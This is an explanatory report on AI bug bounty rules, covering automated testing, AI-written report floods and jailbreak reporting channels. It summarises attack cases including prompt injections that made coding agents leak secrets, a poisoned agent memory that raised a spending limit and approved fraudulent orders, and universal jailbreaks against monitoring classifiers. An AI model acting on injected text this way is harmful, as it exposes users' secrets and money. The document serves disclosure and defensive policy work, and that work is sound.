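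The other companies offer less reassurance. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and lets testers combine several flaws in one report if needed to show impact, but it doesn't promise to consider consequences the tester didn't explore. OpenAI promised in 2024 to give a detailed explanation whenever it downgraded a report, which at least gave the tester something to respond to. Microsoft's advice to stop and make contact protects the data, but doesn't cover how stopping will affect the award.

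Where a flaw allows it, testers can avoid the conflict by demonstrating the full damage on their own accounts. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's website that let an attacker take over the account of anyone who opened a shared link while signed in. The researchers, from Parameter Labs, confirmed that they could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. They used only their own test accounts, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (InternetUA, 2026). They reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it and raised its severity to critical three days later, fixed it on 26 October and paid $5,000.

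That was two and a half times what Uzonyi received for a report with the same priority. OpenAI may have paid more because the demonstration was more complete, or because the flaw put more people at risk. Uzonyi had no comparable way to prove his case, since he hadn't planned a test and couldn't choose whose data appeared.

Even a demonstration on test accounts could raise questions under other vendors' rules. Microsoft prohibits listing files after a successful exploit, and listing a victim's conversations is similar, though the objection is weaker when the tester owns the files. Anthropic lists "account takeovers" among the findings that earn no reward. It probably means attacks on other people's accounts, not flaws that make such attacks possible, but the wording covers both, so a tester who found a similar flaw in Claude would have good reason to ask Anthropic which it means.

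## Automated scanning and the volume of requests

A person testing an assistant by hand can stop as soon as a stranger's data appears, but a program that sends prompts overnight will continue unless its author built in a check, and it may collect fifty records by morning. Companies also restrict automated testing because it adds load to their servers and produces many bad reports.

In an automated test, a program sends an assistant many versions of a prompt, collects the replies and scores them. It may score a reply by searching it for a particular word, or by asking a second language model whether the reply breaks a rule. Two well-known open-source tools are garak, which Nvidia maintains, and Microsoft's PyRIT.

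These programs send far more requests than a person would. Testing 200 wordings on three versions of an assistant, ten times each because the replies vary, takes 6,000 requests. Typing them at one a minute would take 100 hours, while a program sending two a second would finish in 50 minutes. A person would usually try only the most promising wordings, which takes fewer requests but depends on guessing well.

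Companies try to limit traffic that burdens the service, scanners that run with nobody watching, and AI-written reports that nobody has checked. Each of these can occur without the others. A slow script left running over a weekend adds little traffic, but nobody is supervising it. Someone who has a chatbot write up an imaginary flaw and submits the report sends no test traffic, but still wastes a reviewer's time.

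### The clauses on traffic

The table compares Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026, a February 2025 copy of Google's general bounty rules, and OpenAI's rules from 2024. For Microsoft, it combines the rules of engagement with the *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026.

| Company | Traffic | Reports from scanners or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "tools that generate substantial amounts of traffic" | Closes false or theoretical ones; testers must validate every flaw |
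| Google | Discourages tools that automatically generate "very significant volumes" | No separate clause; every report needs a valid attack scenario |
| Microsoft | No automated testing that generates "excessive traffic" | Scanner results need further analysis; many unreviewed reports can lead to removal |
| OpenAI | No disruption of systems; no clause on automation | No separate clause |

None of the four companies specifies a number of requests. A request count would be only a rough measure of computing load anyway, since summarising one long document can take more computing than answering hundreds of greetings.

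Anthropic lists high-traffic tools and denial-of-service attacks as examples of disrupting its systems. This suggests that the ban depends on how much traffic a tool generates, not on whether it is automated. A script that sends one prompt every ten seconds probably complies.

Google's rules are milder. Google asks people not to attempt denial-of-service attacks but only "discourages" heavy scanning. This copy of the rules predates Google's separate AI programme by eight months, so anyone testing an AI product should check that programme's rules too.

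Microsoft also prohibits "network-intensive fuzzing", which means sending software large amounts of random or malformed input to see what breaks, but it encourages fuzzing on virtual machines that testers rent from Azure, its cloud service. Its Copilot bounty applies the same rules of engagement. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack even if it is part of a valid test. This could distort the results if the tester's program counts interrupted attempts as ones the assistant resisted.

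In 2024 OpenAI told testers not to disrupt its systems or harm other users' experience, and a slow script would do neither. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty follows the rules of its security bounty with several additions, so a tester needs to check the current version of both.

### Flaws that involve automation

Some flaws are hard to demonstrate without sending many requests. For example, Google normally gives no reward for reporting a way to find out which accounts exist, unless the tester can show that no rate limits protect users from it. To show this, the tester has to send requests quickly enough that a rate limit should have stopped them.

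Google also pays less for a flaw that is impractical to exploit. One of its examples is a flaw on an acquired company's website that an attacker can exploit only after a million web requests. An exceptional report of this flaw earns $300 instead of $750.

OpenAI's safety bounty rewards ways of bypassing its anti-automation controls, which are meant to block or slow bots. A tester might need some automation to prove such a flaw, but probably not much. A script that gets past a check meant to stop it has already shown the flaw, and sending more requests would only add load.

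Another category is harder to demonstrate with so few requests. OpenAI accepts reports of an agent performing a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website "at scale", but doesn't define the phrase. The safest approach is probably to repeat the action a few times and explain why nothing would prevent thousands more. If OpenAI wants stronger evidence, the tester could ask how much traffic it will allow.

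### Checking what a scanner finds

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a scanner collects 10,000 replies, of which ten are real failures. Its scorer catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 replies. Only 9 of the 109 flagged replies, about 8%, are real failures. A tester could read all 109 in an hour or two. If the tester submits them unread, the company has to read them and answer 109 reports.

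Anthropic closes "false-positive and/or theoretical" reports that were generated by scanners or written by AI, and it requires a working proof of concept with every submission. A real flaw found by a scanner is still eligible if the tester then confirmed it.

Microsoft describes scanners as "common trade practices" that often produce false positives, and wants additional analysis showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw. It doesn't limit how many qualified reports a person may send, but it may suspend or remove someone from the programme for sending many incomplete reports, or many that no human has validated.

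HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, which also applies to people who report flaws to Anthropic through the platform, has the most direct rule on unattended scanners. HackerOne calls automated testing agents "hackbots" and forbids operators to run them fully autonomously. A human expert must investigate and confirm each potential flaw before submitting it. The operator can then collect the bounty as if they had found the flaw by hand.

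HackerOne's rule clearly prohibits a program that finds flaws and files reports by itself. It is less clear about a program that runs overnight and leaves its results for a person to check in the morning. Such a program seems to comply, because the check comes before submission. But the tester remains responsible for anything the program does in the meantime, including reading a stranger's files.

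### Developer access and the consumer app

None of the four companies' bounty rules sets different traffic limits for the consumer app and the API, the paid interface developers use to connect their own software to a model, but the terms of service can treat the two differently. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms prohibited access by bot or script unless it used a developer's API key or Anthropic had explicitly permitted it. A script that used the ordinary Claude website could therefore break those terms even if it generated very little traffic.

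The developer interface is better suited to automated testing. Companies expect programs to use it, limit how fast each customer may send requests, and charge for use, so the tester pays for the load. Staying within the rate limit doesn't authorise a jailbreak, because the usage policy still applies.

Results from the developer interface may not carry over to the app, which adds its own instructions, filters and connections to other services. Microsoft's Copilot bounty, for example, covers consumer products such as the Copilot website, the phone apps and Copilot on WhatsApp, so a tester who found a flaw through a developer interface would have to reproduce it in a covered product to qualify.

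### An audit of 590 programmes

The best available figures on automation rules come from pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). pwnkit is an automated tool for finding security flaws. To find out where they could use it, its developers downloaded the policies of all 590 programmes visible to a researcher's account on HackerOne and sorted them into four groups.

| Policy on automation | Programmes | Share |
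|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discourages or limits it | 198 | 33.6% |
| Doesn't mention it | 259 | 43.9% |
| Expressly allows it, with a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

The developers sorted the policies by searching for words such as "automated" and "scanner" near phrases such as "not allowed". This method can easily misclassify a policy. Anthropic's rules, for example, mention scanners in a sentence about closing bad reports, not in a ban on running scanners. The developers don't report checking a sample by hand, and they keep the underlying data private, so nobody else can check the results.

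Pwnkit's developers also have a commercial interest in the subject, although it isn't obvious which way this would bias the counts. As tool makers, they might want automation to look widely acceptable, but they also promote their tool as one that follows the rules, which is a better selling point if the rules are strict.

The figures are also a poor guide to AI companies, because the audit includes programmes of every kind. About half pay nothing, and 135 were not accepting reports at the time. The developers found that 59 of the 231 programmes that were both open and paid, or about 26%, banned automation. That is slightly more than the share for all 590, so bans were no rarer where testers could earn money.

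### HackerOne's terms on silence and penalties

According to pwnkit's developers, HackerOne's changes of 11 May 2026 mean that a programme's silence on automation "is not implicit consent" to it. They add that if someone runs an automated tool on a programme whose rules don't mention automation, a single complaint is enough to bring a Final Warning. (Their page is dated 6 May but describes the changes as already made, so they may have revised it later.) HackerOne's own documents support only part of these claims.

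The membership terms that HackerOne (2026) put into effect on 11 May bind members to its code of conduct and, when members submit a report, to the relevant programme's policy. The terms have no separate clause on automated testing. In a late November copy of the code, HackerOne "permits and encourages the responsible use of AI tools", including to find flaws. Members must respect each programme's limits on automation and traffic, but HackerOne doesn't address programmes that set no such limits.

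The code requires explicit authorisation for tests that generate excessive traffic, so pwnkit's developers are right that a programme policy that doesn't mention scanning doesn't permit an excessive number of requests. But under the code, that omission alone doesn't make a moderate, supervised scan a violation.

They also overstate the risk of a penalty. HackerOne has one scale for people who submit poor or unverified reports on a large scale, including by misusing AI, and a milder one for those who degrade a service or test unsafely:

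| Offence | Large-scale poor reports | Service degradation or unsafe testing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Final warning | Educational notice |
| Second | 12-month ban | First warning |
| Third | Permanent ban | Second warning |
| Fourth | | Final warning |
| Fifth | | 12-month ban |
| Sixth | | Permanent ban |

One complaint about one report doesn't fit the first scale, and a scan that slows a website would normally come under the second. HackerOne describes these guidelines as a floor and reserves the right to impose a heavier or lighter penalty.

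pwnkit's developers also describe a new type of commercial membership as being for organisations that run automation. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) define it differently. A member is commercial if they are a company, act for one, or receive payment from a third party for their work on the platform. A hobbyist running a scanner for themselves isn't commercial, while an employee testing by hand for a security firm is.

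An extra rule bars commercial members from putting non-public information from the platform, including vulnerability details, into third-party AI tools without permission. An employee could break this rule by pasting a company's confidential reply into an outside chatbot for help drafting an answer, even if the answer was accurate.

### The floods of reports at curl

The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data over the internet, has dealt with large numbers of both bad and good reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project's bug bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

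In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability. The rate fell below 5% in 2025, as people sent in plausible AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. Willison (2025) quotes the project's complaint from that May that it was "effectively being DDoSed", a comparison to a denial-of-service attack. curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN, and anyone curl banned could return the next day with a new account.

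curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. A month later, in Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially". Because curl made both changes at once, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from ending the payments. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

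The number of reports then rose again, but this time most were good. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg judged their quality far higher than before. Each report still took time to verify, and each real vulnerability needed a patch and a public explanation. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, according to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). In a weekly email that October, Stenberg described several days with about ten new reports each.

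curl has since told people to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and to report only the serious ones in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that over 90% of recent submissions were clearly below high severity. Two days later, in Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), he rejected the suggestion that curl should ignore reports made with AI, because they are "typically accurate and correct". A rule requiring validation would have helped curl a good deal in 2025, but it can't do much about accurate reports that arrive faster than people can deal with them.

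Anthropic closes unvalidated scanner reports about its own systems, but it also runs a scanner on other people's software. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes a single email in November that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities from this scanner. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. Stenberg still considered the reports high quality. The scan is consistent with Anthropic's policy on the reports it receives, because curl had asked for it and Anthropic supplied a way to reproduce each finding.

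The comparison with AI assistants is limited because curl's code is public and people can scan it on their own computers. The curl project only has to handle the reports. When people scan an AI assistant over the internet, the company that runs it also has to pay for the computing the scans use.

### How platforms and companies have responded

Other organisations had similar problems in 2026. Reports to Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounties, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were wrong or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple limited open reports after unvalidated AI findings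 filled its queue.

HackerOne has had some success in handling the extra reports. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that volume in the third quarter was 130% higher than a year earlier. The platform now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a paid programme, which should make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports by closing clear duplicates, spam and other simple cases, and a person reviews the report if the researcher comments. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

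Lee, a HackerOne executive, also writes that the proportion of useful reports is rising, which is encouraging, but he gives no figure. Fast handling of critical reports also doesn't show how often the agents wrongly close less serious ones.

### Rare failures

The best argument for automation is that some failures are too rare to find by hand. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen about 100 times in a million, but a tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

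The same arithmetic limits what a clean result proves. If n independent tries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so a hundred clean tries rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

A program sending one request every two seconds would send 30,000 in about 17 hours, so a traffic limit is compatible with thorough testing if it restricts only speed. But a careful tester can't tell whether 30,000 requests in a day is "substantial". Companies could fix this by publishing a rate for security testing. When a programme doesn't specify one, pwnkit defaults to two requests a second.

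Bounties give testers little reason to look for attacks that rarely work. OpenAI, for example, requires a third-party prompt injection to work at least half the time. Automation can still help find attacks that meet this requirement. If one wording in a thousand works reliably, a program that tries each wording five times could find it within 5,000 requests, while a person testing by hand would need unusual luck or skill.

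Some testers avoid the uncertainty by arranging the work with the company. OpenAI set up special configurations for the UK government's AI Security Institute, which sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The institute used both manual and automated methods to find universal jailbreaks that worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to strengthen its monitoring. OpenAI doesn't say which method found which jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell how many the institute would have found by hand.

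## Products built on another company's model

OpenAI runs both its models and the systems that monitor them, so it could arrange special tests with the AI Security Institute. But many assistants combine parts from several companies, and permission to test one company's part doesn't extend to the others.

A shop with a chatbot may rent a model from an AI company, write the chatbot's instructions and connect it to a tool that looks up orders. When a customer asks where their parcel is, the shop's software sends the question and the instructions to the AI company's servers. The model responds with a request to use the tool, the tool fetches the order, perhaps from a delivery firm's computers, and the model puts the result into a sentence. A single question can therefore involve three companies' systems, and the answer contains the customer's data.

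Each company can authorise testing only on the systems it controls. If the shop invites people to test its chatbot, the delivery firm may still treat the testers' requests as an attack. The model maker may also object to jailbreaks, because the shop accepted the maker's usage policy when it rented the model. An invitation from the model maker does not authorise anyone to test the shop's order tool.

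### Suppliers and connected tools

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excluded third parties' systems, "even where under an Anthropic domain". If a help page with an Anthropic address ran on a supplier's servers, for example, Anthropic told testers to follow the supplier's disclosure rules. The May 2026 bounty rules no longer contain this passage, but they refer only to testing "Anthropic's systems". Under these rules, Anthropic may also, at its discretion, pay a tester $100 for reporting a flaw that another company, such as a supplier, fixes with Anthropic's coordination.

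An assistant that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reaches outside tools through an MCP server, a program that anyone can write and run. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that custom apps connected to ChatGPT in this way run outside OpenAI's environment. OpenAI does not develop or verify them, and they have their own terms and conditions. This is presumably why OpenAI requires MCP tests to comply with third parties' terms.

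When ChatGPT changes data through a custom app, either OpenAI or whoever runs the app's server can be responsible for a flaw. OpenAI designs ChatGPT to ask the user before making such a change, so if ChatGPT skipped that step, the flaw would be OpenAI's. If the user approved deleting one calendar entry and the server deleted the whole calendar, the fault would lie with the server's operator.

OpenAI accepts reports of flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek. A flaw can therefore be eligible for a reward even if a third party's terms forbid the test needed to prove it. Testers can often avoid this conflict by running their own MCP server with invented data, because the only third-party terms that then apply are those of the company hosting the server.

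Some tests involve many companies. Researchers got a test entry into nine of 11 directories that distribute MCP integrations, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers*. The entry ran only harmless commands, but anyone repeating the experiment for OpenAI's bounty would still have to check every directory's terms.

Anthropic created MCP, but in a notice accompanying its sample servers, it limits rewards for flaws in MCP software to the development kits it maintains, which programmers use to build their own servers. It published the samples for teaching and pays nothing for flaws in them. If a shop copied a flawed sample into its product, the shop would need to be told about the flaw.

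### OpenAI's models and customers' agents at Microsoft

Microsoft tells Copilot testers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, but doesn't explain how to distinguish them from flaws in the instructions and filters that Microsoft adds. A tester could try the same prompt in ChatGPT, but a different result wouldn't show where the flaw is, because OpenAI adds instructions and filters too. Reporting an ordinary jailbreak to OpenAI won't earn the tester a reward.

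Microsoft accepts more responsibility for other companies' code than for their models. Its *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) extends rewards to any critical flaw that directly and demonstrably affects Microsoft's online services, whoever owns the code. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that this change has led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards. Yet Microsoft has kept the line about OpenAI's model in its Copilot rules, probably because it can patch or replace a faulty open-source component, while perhaps only OpenAI can retrain its model.

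Microsoft also separates its tools for building agents from the agents its customers build. It pays a bounty of up to $30,000 for a Critical prompt injection in Copilot Studio, which lets people make agents without writing code. That is nearly four times the maximum for the consumer version of Copilot. However, the bounty excludes flaws in apps that users created and security settings that customers got wrong. For its 2026 hacking event, Microsoft similarly excluded any user-created agent with "an insecure design or implementation".

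Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that leaked credit card details and booked a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to how the agent interpreted requests and to its overly broad permission to update records, not to the platform's underlying code. If that is right, Microsoft would probably exclude the flaw, because whoever built the agent chose its permissions.

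Microsoft may still fix problems that it doesn't reward people for reporting. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* reports that Microsoft fixed a problem that had let an agent made with Copilot Studio leak customer data.

### What GitHub counts as a flaw in Copilot

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform that hosts software projects. It is a separate product from Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft maintains some of its features. Reports about the Copilot Chat extension and inline suggestions in the code editor Visual Studio Code go to Microsoft, while GitHub handles reports about Copilot's command-line version and the coding agent that works on GitHub's own platform.

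GitHub already knows that text in a repository can influence Copilot, including "invisible" text that people wouldn't notice, so a report that demonstrates only this earns nothing. The table shows what else a tester must prove. Its rules date from November 2026, four months after the restructuring that Cassell announced in *Next chapter* (2026).

| Part of Copilot | What GitHub considers known or intended | What an eligible report must show |
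|---|---|---|
| Answers and suggestions | Untrusted text changes what Copilot writes | Extra privileges, data from another repository or customer, or an action that bypasses a required confirmation or other control |
| Changes to a project | The user approves a change that untrusted text influenced | Copilot applied the change without the usual confirmation |
| Coding agent | The agent reads its assigned repository and follows text in a task description | The agent reached something outside that repository, or its changes skipped a required review |
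| GitHub's MCP server | Text persuades the model to use a tool, even one marked read-only | The server itself exceeded the user's access rights |

In the last row, GitHub treats the "read-only" label as advice to the assistant, so a tool with that label may still be able to change things. GitHub enforces limits through the user's token, a string that works like a key and determines what the server may do for that user. If the token permits a change, a misleading label alone doesn't make the change a security flaw.

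In its 2026 statement on shared responsibility, GitHub links its stricter approach to a sharp rise in reports that show no real security impact. It wants a working proof of concept and considers a report incomplete if it says "this could lead to" a problem without showing that it does. Reports in known ineligible categories may hurt the tester's reputation on HackerOne. If a report has little security impact but leads to a small fix, GitHub sends merchandise instead of money.

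GitHub's main justification is that users choose what to trust. It hosts over 600 million repositories, some malicious, and expects people to review code before running it. GitHub says that if an attack works only when the victim seeks out the attacker's content, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". This fairly describes someone who downloads a stranger's program and runs it without reviewing it.

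GitHub's reasoning about trusted content is less convincing for AI tools. GitHub lists "asking an AI tool to analyze untrusted code" as an example of trusting content, but a cautious developer might ask because they don't trust the code yet. Reviewing the content first doesn't help much if it contains invisible instructions. GitHub's detailed Copilot rules are more generous than the statement suggests. Under them, GitHub accepts an injection that crosses one of the listed boundaries, regardless of whether the user should have trusted the text.

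The boundary can be hard to locate. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan got three companies' agents to reveal access keys and other secrets. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot finding as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 for it in March. Under the current wording of the rules, a tester would have to argue that a secret the agent could already use lay outside its assigned repository, or that revealing it bypassed some other control.

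In the other case, the security firm Adversa AI got Copilot's command-line version to send a developer's secrets to an outside server in Autopilot, a mode that lets the agent work on its own. 三村 (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* that GitHub doesn't treat this as a vulnerability. GitHub's position would fit the rule on confirmations if the user had chosen to work without them. The case also exposes a weakness in the rule, because an attack can't bypass confirmation in a product that never asks for it.

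### Open WebUI's accepted risk

Open WebUI is open-source software that people install on their own servers to give users a chat interface to a language model. Its developers don't supply the model. Open WebUI's *LLM Output Unpredictability* classes prompt injection and jailbreaks as inherent to language models and therefore out of scope on their own. It argues that no change to Open WebUI's code could guarantee that a model never produces harmful output.

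Open WebUI's developers accept reports of injections that expose a flaw in their code, such as a failed permission check. Open WebUI's *Agentic Application Risks* states, "The test is where the defect lives, not who triggered it." If a built-in tool for reading notes fails to check whose notes they are, and an injected instruction makes an agent read a colleague's, the missing check is a vulnerability. If the tool checks correctly and the agent deletes its own user's notes after reading a malicious web page, the developers consider that a risk of using agents, however serious the damage.

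The outcome can be different under GitHub's rules in the second case. If the tool normally required confirmation and the injected text got around it, GitHub might accept the report. Open WebUI would probably accept it too if a bug in its code had let the agent skip the confirmation. But if the person running the server had not set up confirmations, Open WebUI's developers would treat that as a configuration issue.

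The position of Open WebUI's developers is easier to defend than GitHub's because they control less. Whoever installs Open WebUI picks the model, grants the permissions and decides who may add tools, which can run any code on the server. The developers have no intended behaviour against which to judge a tool that a user wrote. GitHub runs Copilot's coding agent itself and decides what it may access.

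Open WebUI's *Security Policy* offers reporters public credit but no money. It is more lenient than GitHub's about honest mistakes, since a good-faith report that turns out to be out of scope never counts against the reporter.

### The case for holding the product company responsible

The opposing view is that a company can't blame the model for misusing access that the company gave it. The shop didn't train its model, but it chose to let the model look up orders, and it decided which orders the model could see and whether it could cancel them. Customers have no say in these choices and usually can't find out what they were. If the industry knows that injected text can mislead a model, a product company should design for that, just as it designs for customers who mistype their passwords.

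Guan's other two reports give this view some support. Anthropic's and Google's agents ran on GitHub's service for automated jobs, and the misleading text reached them through GitHub. Both companies still paid bounties for the flaws in their own agents, though Anthropic paid only $100 for a flaw it rated critical.

The Next Web also describes a purchasing agent with a spending limit of $10,000. Attackers altered its memory to show a limit of $500,000, and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. If the payment system was supposed to enforce the limit and didn't, Open WebUI's developers would call that an ordinary defect. If the limit existed only in the agent's memory, the tool worked as designed, and by their test nothing was broken. On the opposing view, the mistake was leaving a spending limit to something that strangers can manipulate.

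The opposing view seems right about who should prevent the loss, because only the company deploying the agent can put a spending limit in the payment system. That doesn't mean the company should pay for every demonstration that its model can be persuaded. Showing that the payment system lacks the limit is a much more useful finding than getting the agent to boast about its budget, because the company can fix the missing limit.

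### An order from the tester's second account

Suppose a tester has two accounts with the shop and has ordered a blue teapot using the second. They sign in to the first and ask the chatbot about recent orders, and it describes the teapot and gives the delivery address.

The tester should first look for an innocent explanation. The shop may have merged the accounts because they share a phone number or payment card. Many shops let anyone track a parcel with the order number and postcode, so if the tester typed both into the chat, the tool may have worked as designed. The result is much more worrying if the accounts have nothing in common and the tester supplied neither detail.

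The shop's rules apply first because the test took place on its systems. Owning both accounts keeps strangers' data out of the test, but it doesn't give the tester permission to test the chatbot. If the shop has a disclosure policy that covers the chatbot, the tester can rely on it. If it doesn't, a model maker's bounty program can't authorize the test, because it covers only the maker's own systems.

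The model maker's usage policy matters less here, because the tester may never have agreed to it and an ordinary question about recent orders doesn't bypass a model's safeguards. However, the shop may have copied parts of the policy into its own terms. If the tester had used a jailbreak to get the same answer, they would also have to consider the maker's ban on bypassing safeguards.

The right recipient depends on which part failed:

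| What went wrong | Who can fix it |
|---|---|
| The shop's tool didn't check which account was signed in | The shop |
| A delivery firm's tool received the correct account but returned another account's order | The delivery firm, with the shop able to disconnect the tool |
| The platform used to build the chatbot ignored a restriction that the shop had set | The platform's owner, such as Microsoft for Copilot Studio |
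| The model maker's servers mixed up data from two requests | The model maker |

The tester can't see which of these happened, but the shop can check its logs for the account and order that the tool received. The tester should report to the shop first, giving the time of the conversation and explaining that they own both accounts. The missing check is by far the most likely cause. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) treats a nearly identical failure as an ordinary breach of confidentiality, which companies can rate with the same scoring system they use for other software flaws.

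The tester's report also needs to say that the second account stands in for another customer. Open WebUI's developers don't count a flaw as a vulnerability if it affects only the reporter's own data or account. Read literally, that rule would exclude the teapot order, since it belongs to the tester. The developers presumably don't mean to reject two-account tests, but they want the proof to identify who else the flaw could harm, which here is any customer whose order the chatbot would reveal in the same way.

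Sending the report to every company at once could break the shop's confidentiality rules. Open WebUI's developers, for example, permanently ban reporters who publicly disclose a flaw early, and their confidentiality rule also covers telling other organisations. If the shop finds that its own tool worked correctly, it can contact the delivery firm or the model maker, or agree that the tester should.

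## Where jailbreak reports go and when they may be published

A tester who finds a missing account check knows to write to the shop first, because the shop can fix it. It is less clear where to report an ordinary jailbreak. The public bounties exclude it, but the companies still want to hear about it and have set up other channels.

### Channels outside the public bounties

Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email at modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. Since May 2025, it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on social media or in forums, provided the jailbreaks elicit information about biological threats (Anthropic, 2025).

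Google has changed its preferred channel. In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox wanted detailed reports sent to the bounty site first and wrote that Google would explore ways to collect the technical details it needed without invading users' privacy. Ten months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn directed content problems to the feedback function inside each product, which collects some of those details automatically. This is convenient for Google, but Kotsovinos and Flynn don't promise the sender a reply. A researcher who expects to cite the report later has reason to keep a separate record.

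Microsoft uses the same portal for content problems as for security flaws. The reporter selects "AI derived harm" under "Security Impact", and Microsoft decides whether the problem is in scope for investigation. Its guide to AI flaws lists eleven categories of content, from weapons information to unfair treatment of particular groups. Microsoft doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material through the portal and directs reporters to its in-product reporting features instead.

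Microsoft's guide classes a rude word as "inappropriate language", but Microsoft won't necessarily investigate a report of one. It considers how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model, so a report is weak if the user had to try hard to make the model swear. Copilot rewards depend on severity, which Microsoft doesn't rate for content problems, so a content report has no obvious place in the reward table even if Microsoft takes it seriously.

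OpenAI is the least specific of the four companies about where to report jailbreaks. It encourages people to report them, but when it announced its safety bounty, it named no inbox for ordinary jailbreaks and invited interested researchers to apply to its private programmes.

### What a usable report contains

A report is usable if someone else can repeat the test. In its *Report an issue and submission guidelines*, Microsoft asks for the product and version, any special configuration, step-by-step instructions that work on a fresh installation, and how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Microsoft wrote this list with ordinary software in mind. A report about a language model needs more information, because the same steps may not produce the same answer.

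| Detail | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | Staff can look up the exact exchange |
| Product, model and version | Closely related models respond differently |
| Date and time | The company may have adjusted the model since |
| The whole conversation, in order | Earlier messages can affect later answers |
| Settings, files and connected services | These can add text that the model reads |
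| Number of attempts and successes | Staff know how many times to try before giving up |

Reporters can easily forget the last item, the count of successes and attempts, but the company's staff need it to interpret their own failed attempts. Suppose a chatbot used a rude word in 7 of 20 attempts. If the true rate is 35%, the chance that five attempts by staff will all fail is only about 12%. If the word appeared once in 20 attempts and the true rate is 5%, that chance is 77%.

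A jailbreak report can also name the wrong model. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. This may be because Anthropic redirects questions on sensitive topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, as described in Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. A tester who selects one model and receives an answer from another could report the wrong one in good faith. It is safer to record the model selected and any notice that the assistant has switched models.

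If the answer is dangerous, the reporter probably shouldn't paste it into an email. Sending the conversation identifier instead lets staff find the answer without creating another copy. If the company offers no identifier, the reporter could describe the answer in general terms and ask how to send the full text.

### The programmes that invite jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks in private programmes, which give participants a fixed target and a set of test questions.

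| Programme | Target | Top award |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Safeguards it had not yet released | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 copy | Filters on its most advanced model | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent; ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5; ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop; five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
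| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 |

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* set the pattern for later programmes in 2024. Experienced testers applied for an invitation, and those admitted got access to a system that Anthropic had not yet deployed. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. That round covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The standing programme concentrates on biological threats.

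The filters in the later rounds are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that apply written principles about which content to allow. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current filters, for authorised testing only. It grades the answers they obtain for detail and accuracy and bases the award on the grade, so someone who gets past the filters but receives vague or incorrect information may earn much less than $35,000.

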